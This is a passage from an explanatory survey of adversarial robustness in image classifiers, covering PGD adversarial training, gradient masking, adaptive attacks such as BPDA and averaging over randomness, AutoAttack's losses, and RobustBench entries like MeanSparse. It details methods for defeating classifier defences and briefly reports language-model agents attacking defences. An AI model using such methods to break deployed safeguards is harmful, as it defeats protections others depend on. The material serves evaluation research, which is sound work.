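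Both results were large improvements over ordinary training, which gave the MNIST network 99.2% clean accuracy but 6.4% under FGSM, and the wide CIFAR-10 network 95.2% clean accuracy but 3.5% under 20-step PGD. After FGSM training, the wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but had 0.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

The two robust accuracy figures come from attacks of very different strength, with up to 2,000 gradients computed per image on MNIST and only 20 on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues said that other attack settings did not significantly lower CIFAR-10 accuracy, so a longer attack would probably have widened the gap between the datasets only slightly.

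Mądry and colleagues also examined the first layer of the MNIST network. Training had left only three of its 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel below a threshold to zero, which removes small perturbations of the black background. This works because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

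### Later attacks on the released networks

Mądry and colleagues also set up two public competitions, the *MNIST challenge* and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (both Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They published the training code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret, so early entrants had to compute their attacks on other networks. The best of these black-box attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10. In October and December 2017 the organisers released the weights and opened rankings for white-box attacks.

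| White-box attack | MNIST network at 0.3 | CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD, several starts | 89.62% (50 starts) | 45.21% (10 starts) |
| Best entry in the challenge | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The last row comes from Croce and Hein, whose AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks. They give 89.62% and 47.04% as the previously reported accuracies. These are the challenge figures, so they probably attacked the challenge networks rather than the ones that scored 89.3% and 45.8%. If so, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 challenge network fell by three percentage points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and subtracting 44.04% from the better-known 45.8% would compare two different networks.

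The conjecture about first-order attacks held up fairly well. On MNIST, twelve further entries over nearly four years lowered the upper bound on accuracy by only 1.62 percentage points compared with PGD using 50 starts. But one of the stronger entries, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one run of 5,000 queries reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the two versions of Auto-PGD each reduced it to 90.57%.

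A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the gradients, and Carlini and colleagues treat a failure to do so as a sign that the gradients are misleading. The thresholds in the first layer may be the cause here. A pixel just below a threshold does not affect the filter's output, so the gradient through that filter is zero, even though a larger permitted change would push the pixel over the threshold and change the output. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks and left 53.10% accuracy.

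The RobustBench leaderboard ranks the 2017 CIFAR-10 network 79th out of 99, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The original claim about its robustness was nearly right, which was unusual for defences of that period. The top entry, a much larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy.

### How 0.3 and 8/255 became conventions

Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted set to reflect which images people see as similar to the original, but they gave no reason for choosing the specific values 0.3 and 8/255. Earlier work had used other values, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' 0.25 on MNIST.

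The two budgets probably spread because the networks became the standard baseline. Robust accuracies are comparable only at the same budget, and anyone with a new defence wanted to show that it beat a network that had survived public attack. The released code and weights had the budgets built in, and the challenges accepted only attacks that stayed within them. Later authors also copied the training settings. Ding and colleagues, for example, used them by default on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

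By 2020 the convention was established. Croce and Hein collected published defences against l-infinity attacks, and all nine of the MNIST networks they collected had a budget of 0.3. Of the 31 CIFAR-10 networks without random components, 25 had a budget of 8/255, three had 0.031 (8/255 rounded down), and the other three had 4/255 or 0.02.

Rounding the standard budget of 8/255 to 0.031 reduces it slightly, to about 7.9/255. RobustBench marks seven entries that used the rounded value. The difference is negligible if pixels can take fractional values, as they usually can in these tests. But if an attacker had to submit a valid 8-bit image, 0.031 would allow each pixel to change by only seven levels instead of eight.

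Testing networks at a shared budget makes them comparable on one dataset, but it also makes the result depend on the budget used in training. When Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at other budgets, its accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3. This means 0.3 is the largest budget the network can withstand, and it would have looked far less robust if the conventional budget were slightly larger.

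## Defences that only made gradients useless

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 held up well under later attacks, but most other defences of that period lost nearly all their reported robustness, usually because of gradient masking. A model masks its gradients if they are useless to an attacker even though the l-infinity box around the image still contains adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail to find those examples, so accuracy under these attacks can be far above robust accuracy.

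### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined the white-box defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine relied on masked gradients. Attacks that kept to each paper's threat model defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The table lists the results that allow an l-infinity comparison, all at a budget of 0.031 (8/255 rounded down).

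| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy reported by its authors | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested with one step only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

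A method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not proposed as a defence, kept 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attacks on the other two defences used Euclidean budgets. One of these defences, which transformed ImageNet photographs before classifying them, fell to 0%. The other, Defense-GAN, kept 55% on MNIST, so the attack on it succeeded only partially.

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of either. PGD training kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, which adds attacked images from an earlier network to the training set, kept only 15% at 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%. The original cascade paper had reported a similarly low figure because its evaluation used a strong attack.

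Gradient masking had reversed the ranking of the defences. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than PGD training alone, but it had appeared more robust, with 80% accuracy under attack against 47%. Its training images came from a weak attack, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

### Three causes and their remedies

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they distinguish three causes. Masking can also arise during training through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to defeat FGSM.

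The first is a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, and the gradient is zero except at the jumps between levels. The remedy is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth function that resembles it. Many defences use a step $g$ that cleans the image and changes it only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$. The stand-in can then be the identity function, which gives

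$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The stand-in makes each gradient slightly wrong on the backward pass, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using it on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences, probably because the attacker was then searching for the weaknesses of a different model.

Randomness is another cause. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units in every layer, and random resizing changes the scale and position of the image before each prediction. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker should instead average over draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ of the random transformation:

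$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Averaging gradients over ten random draws per step was enough to defeat activation pruning. Accuracy fell below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible", but averaging over draws reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

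Gradients can also vanish or explode. Some defences run a network many times to clean the image before classifying it, which amounts to one extremely deep network. The chain rule multiplies a factor for every layer. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give almost 14,000. The remedy is to reformulate the problem so that the gradient does not pass through the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$:

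$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

In simpler cases, changing the loss can be enough, such as using the margin loss against overconfident networks. The remedies also overlap. PixelDefend cleans images with a long chain of computations that makes gradients vanish, and Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by using a differentiable stand-in.

### Warning signs

Masking often shows in results that should be impossible if the attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs.

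- **One-step attacks beat iterated attacks.** An attacker with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, so the iterated attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** The gradients are then misleading, as they probably were when Square Attack beat Auto-PGD on the 2017 MNIST network.
- **Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget.** The attacker could then replace the image with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy is a failure of the search.
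- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** A search with directions to follow should not lose to 100,000 blind guesses.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** A larger box usually contains many more adversarial examples.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported a sign that its defence had only made gradients useless, but did not identify it as one. Adversarial images computed on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

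The 2019 evaluation checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes these tests and others that isolate the cause. If a defence uses randomness, the evaluator should fix it to one value and confirm that the attack succeeds, then restore it gradually. Attacks should also succeed once the evaluator removes the parts of the defence that are meant to provide robustness. If they still fail, some incidental part is blocking them. For transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a substitute network, the checklist recommends a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible.

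Carlini and colleagues warned against treating the checklist as a test to pass. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the 2017 networks, among the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy all of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had nevertheless begun to use the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. Noise also defeats most gradient-free attacks, so the black-box attack does no better than the white-box one, and the sign is absent even though both attacks have failed. The absence of an impossible result is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluation is right, although the presence of one shows that it is wrong.

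### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know. If the designers change the defence afterwards, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again. Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had made evaluations reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different strategies, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them.

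The new attacks needed no new techniques. Many defence authors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that poorly measured success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and often targeted only the one or two components the defence depended on.

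One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial images by adding noise and checking how the network's logits change. Standard attacks are easy for it to catch. PGD pushes the network's confidence in the wrong class abnormally high, while attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a perturbed image with the same logits:

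$$\min_{x' \in S_\varepsilon(x)} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The original paper claimed that its detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector caught 17% of attacks that maximised the right quantity, and none that also averaged over the noise. The original paper's attack had averaged over the noise too, but it failed to defeat the detector because it maximised the wrong quantity.

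Another defence, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units are kept, which makes the output jump. The loss along a line through image space is a series of short plateaus, many of them within a 0.1% change to the image. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one.

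"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Its attacks took 20 to 40 steps with no restarts, and its main black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy. Such attacks are often weak because networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples apparently by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps in the loss. This attack used about two million evaluations per image and reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%, respectively. They concluded that the defence had made adversarial training worse.

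RobustBench lists a k-winners-take-all network at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a better attack. AutoAttack therefore overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, even though it includes a gradient-free search. Both figures are well above the 0.16% in the 2020 study, so the network or the attack probably differed from the one used there.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

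*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more recent defence of this kind. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and passes them through the network together. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes one of the highest rescaled scores for each class instead of the average.

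Without adversarial training, the defence reportedly had 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its gradients also appeared useful. An attack that started from a plain grey image and followed the gradients towards a class produced recognisable features of that class, as attacks on robust networks often do.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and strengthened the attack in stages.

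| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws, adjusted steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

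The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing perturbations on a copy of the defence with CrossMax replaced. These perturbations worked better against the full defence than perturbations computed on the defence itself, which shows that CrossMax was masking gradients. The figures come from only 100 images, so the choice of images alone gives the final ones a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small compared with the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

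Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test for attacks that another group had devised. The evaluator retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack should succeed every time, but it found only 60% of the examples. The defence's developers could have run this test before publishing.

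The first version of the re-evaluation reported almost no remaining robustness, but its attack had a serious error. The attack ran in rounds, each starting from the output of the previous one, and applied the budget of 8/255 to each round separately. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured total changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three. With the default of 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected results. Fort's own attack stayed within the budget and left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence. He calls this figure preliminary. It does not contradict the 13.6%, because it is an upper bound for a different network.

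### Does the result depend on the evaluator?

If every defence needs its own attack, a robustness figure partly measures the skill and patience of whoever designed that attack, which is a serious objection to comparing figures from different papers. A defence that specialists have attacked for months will look worse than an equally weak one that only its authors have tested. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones, and that in the re-evaluation of the 2018 conference defences, re-implementing them had taken five times as much work as attacking them.

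Anyone can check a successful attack, however much skill it took to find, so low robust accuracy figures are easier to trust than high ones. An unskilled evaluator leaves the upper bound on robust accuracy too high, but cannot push it below the true value without breaking the rules of the threat model. The error in the first "Ensemble everything everywhere" evaluation did break those rules, and a simple check would have caught it. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk, and a separate program measures the perturbations and tests the images on the original defence.

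Evaluators can also learn the necessary skill. Tramèr and colleagues described their reasoning and failed attempts for each of the thirteen defences so that others could learn the method, and Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques. Teaching the skill only partly answers the objection, because it does not make evaluators equally thorough.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented an attempt to automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language-model agent, given a defence's paper and code, could produce images that fool it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from published research and 24 that the creators of a course on robustness evaluation had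 rewritten to be easy to analyse.

An agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research defences. Another agent, with a stronger model, defeated 54% of the course defences and 21% of the research defences. The gap between the two sets suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Giving a model the paper that had already broken a defence did not significantly help, so knowing the right attack was not enough. These results date from March 2025, and newer models may do much better. Defeating an implementation in the benchmark does not prove that the defence itself is broken, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

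*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) screens models for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. The software flags a model if at least two of three signals exceed their thresholds: the average length of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the sensitivity of the gradient to noise. Talluri reports that it detected 92% of masked configurations. But there were only twelve, and Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that rate on those same twelve, so the figure is not evidence of how well the screen works on new defences.

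Talluri also tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and two exceeded the threshold for gradient length. Those two had the lowest accuracy of the ten under AutoAttack, at 60.27% and 43.21%, but low accuracy is not a sign of masking, and he reports no stronger attack that lowers either figure. Gradient length is also a poor signal for vanishing gradients, one of the three causes of masking, because a network with this problem would score close to zero. The software would flag such a network only if both other signals exceeded their thresholds.

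## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that robustness figures would depend less on the evaluator. Its four attacks have fixed settings, so anyone who tests a given network gets nearly the same result. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody has found one.

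### The step-size rule of Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. It takes clipped gradient-sign steps like ordinary PGD, but the user sets only the number of steps. The step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$, which is enough to cross the whole box in one move, and the attack halves it when progress stalls. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the search while the steps are long:

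$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big)$$

The attack reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
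- The highest loss found so far has not risen since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

After halving, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

With a budget of 8/255, the first steps are 16/255 long. The attack keeps this step size after step 22 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If it halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, the step size is 1/255 after step 70. The search therefore explores the box first, then refines the best point it found. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint is at step 220, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

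Auto-PGD did better than the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which an extreme fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy can fail when a network's logits are very large, because its gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ are the logits in decreasing order, then

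$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, as in the margin loss. The denominator is the highest logit minus the third highest. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales both differences equally, and adding a constant to all the logits leaves both differences unchanged, so the loss stays the same in either case.

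Suppose the correct class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 4 and 1. The DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. If the designer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4. The same scaling raises the network's probability for the correct class from about 0.88 to within about $10^{-87}$ of 1. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

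The denominator uses the third-largest logit rather than the second-largest because, for a correctly classified image, the numerator is already the gap between the two largest logits. Dividing by that same gap would fix the loss at −1 and make its gradient zero.

The margin loss avoids the rounding problem in this example, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The margin and DLR losses are about equally strong on most networks. At worst, the margin loss left accuracy 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, while DLR never left it more than five points higher than the margin loss did.

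AutoAttack uses cross-entropy for one run of Auto-PGD and a targeted version of DLR for the other. To push an image towards a chosen wrong class $t$, the attack maximises

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The average in the denominator prevents the ratio from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked class. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so the attack targets all of them. Across the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, targeted attacks did better than untargeted attacks with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases. On one network, they lowered accuracy by a further 12.5 points.

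### Four attacks, one count

Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Square Attack is a black-box check on the other three because it doesn't use gradients, which can be misleading.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it. The attacks run one after another, each on the images still classified correctly, so AutoAttack finishes sooner on weak networks. The table gives accuracy under each attack alone and under all four combined.

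| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, 2017 PGD training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

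On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, 24 of the 10,000 test images survived the targeted attack but not the other attacks. On the k-winners network, FAB left accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%, so it found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack did much better than any gradient-based attack. The most severe failure in the study was with cross-entropy, which left 89.48% accuracy on another CIFAR-10 network where the targeted attack left 0%.

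Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, and on all but one it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten points on 13 of them. On the one exception, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported. That network's designers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks, and beat the best gradient-based attack by up to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10 it was usually by far the weakest. Comparing the two datasets with PGD alone therefore makes MNIST networks look too robust relative to CIFAR-10 networks, because they lose more accuracy when a gradient-free attack is added.

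### The leaderboard and its entry rules

The main task on RobustBench is CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and the full test set of 10,000 images. RobustBench has similar leaderboards for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or SVHN. The ImageNet test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images. Anyone submitting a network must provide a public paper and normally the weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves.

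Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model. The first is models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that use thermometer encoding. The second is models that make random choices during prediction, because the label for the same image can vary between runs and robust accuracy then needs another definition. The third is models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, such as Defense-GAN, because computing a gradient through the optimisation loop is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. These are largely the designs that obfuscate gradients, and each usually needs its own attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere" adds random noise to its inputs, so it would be ineligible.

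A randomised defence excluded by the rules isn't necessarily weak. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules could discourage research on excluded designs, and say they will relax them when a reliable standard test exists. Until then, they prefer reliable scores to a leaderboard that accepts every defence.

Each entry lists its clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any valid attack and determines the entry's rank. The software warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack with 30 restarts had found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed on the k-winners network. Most of the nine MNIST networks would probably trigger the same warning.

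### From 44.04% to 73.71%

The top network in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher than the 2017 network's. Better training methods, more data and larger networks all contributed to the difference, and comparisons with other entries can roughly separate their effects.

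The 2017 network is a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as a standard residual network. The best entry with this architecture and no additional images has 58.04% robust accuracy. Improved training on the same 50,000 images therefore accounts for about 14 of the 30 points. Larger networks add almost no robust accuracy if the training data stays the same. A network twice as wide reaches 58.09%, and the best WideResNet-70-16 without additional images, which is deeper and wider, reaches 57.61%.

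More data makes a larger difference. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two WideResNet-70-16 entries, one with 57.14% accuracy and the other, trained with extra images from outside CIFAR-10, with 65.87%. Later entries replace the outside images with synthetic ones from a generative model. In the next table, the first column of scores comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and the second from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

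| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

With synthetic data, the largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest in both columns. The difference between the columns shows the effect of the amount of data less clearly, because the two papers also generated their images differently. In 2023 another WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images, fewer than the 100 million in the table, so the quality of the images evidently matters as well as their number.

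Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects together. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Increasing either one shrinks its own term, but $E$ remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Image quality also affects how best to divide computation between network size and dataset size. With the poorest generator, the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 5.4 times as large and a dataset 1.9 times as large. With a good generator, the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7.

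Earlier record-holding networks were trained with more computation than their level of robustness required. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best method with 20% less training computation, then used more computation to train the network that now leads the leaderboard. That network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

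Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and a small human study by the same group found a similar ceiling. Reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what the top network used. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that larger training runs alone won't match human accuracy soon.

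The leaderboard marks the top network as using no extra data because that column counts only real images. A note below the paper's title mentions the synthetic images used in training. Comparisons of training methods or architectures should therefore take these notes into account and use entries with similar training data and network size.

### MeanSparse

Two methods on the leaderboard show how a change to a finished network can raise its score under AutoAttack without making it more robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed adding an operator in front of every activation function of an adversarially trained network. The operator works on one channel of the network's internal features at a time. It needs the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set, and replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

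$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The method leaves the weights unchanged and computes the statistics in one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set, which takes less than two minutes. Amini and colleagues then search for a value of $\alpha$ that raises robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. On the top network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to a record 75.28%.

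The operator also masks gradients. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and the operator blocks values up to 0.2. Inputs of 0.18 and 0.19 both give an output of 0, so the gradient there is zero. At 0.21, the value passes through and the output jumps from 0 to 0.21. An attacker may be able to cause that jump but has no gradient pointing towards it. Many features lie outside the blocked range, so the gradient of the whole network is not zero and the operator complies with RobustBench's first rule.

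Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking and tested for it on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record-holding ones. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the operator raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is weak support for the claim, because the gradient-based attack had already reduced accuracy on the same network to 50.37%. Square Attack missed many known adversarial examples, so its results provide little evidence about examples that both attacks missed.

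They also designed an adaptive attack that penalised changes to features in the blocked range, which directed the perturbation towards features that would pass through. It lowered accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the network without the operator. But this attack avoided the blocked features and was not designed to push them out of the range.

A differentiable substitute for the operator gives the attacker a gradient inside the blocked range as well. RobustBench reports that both versions of Auto-PGD with such a substitute reduced the record network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the operator. The warning for unreliable results had not triggered. The table shows a larger correction for a second network with MeanSparse.

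| Entry | AutoAttack | Best-known accuracy | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

These figures remove the evidence that the operator improves robustness, but they don't quite prove that it does harm, because the base networks' scores are also upper bounds and a better attack might lower them.

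### A neural ODE on top of a robust network

The last row of the table is a network with a neural ODE, a layer whose output is the solution of an ordinary differential equation. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, place this layer between the main network and the final classification. The main network turns the image into a feature vector $z(0)$, which then evolves for a time $T$ according to

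$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

The final classification uses $z(T)$. An ordinary residual network does something similar in discrete steps, adding $f(z)$ to the features at each layer.

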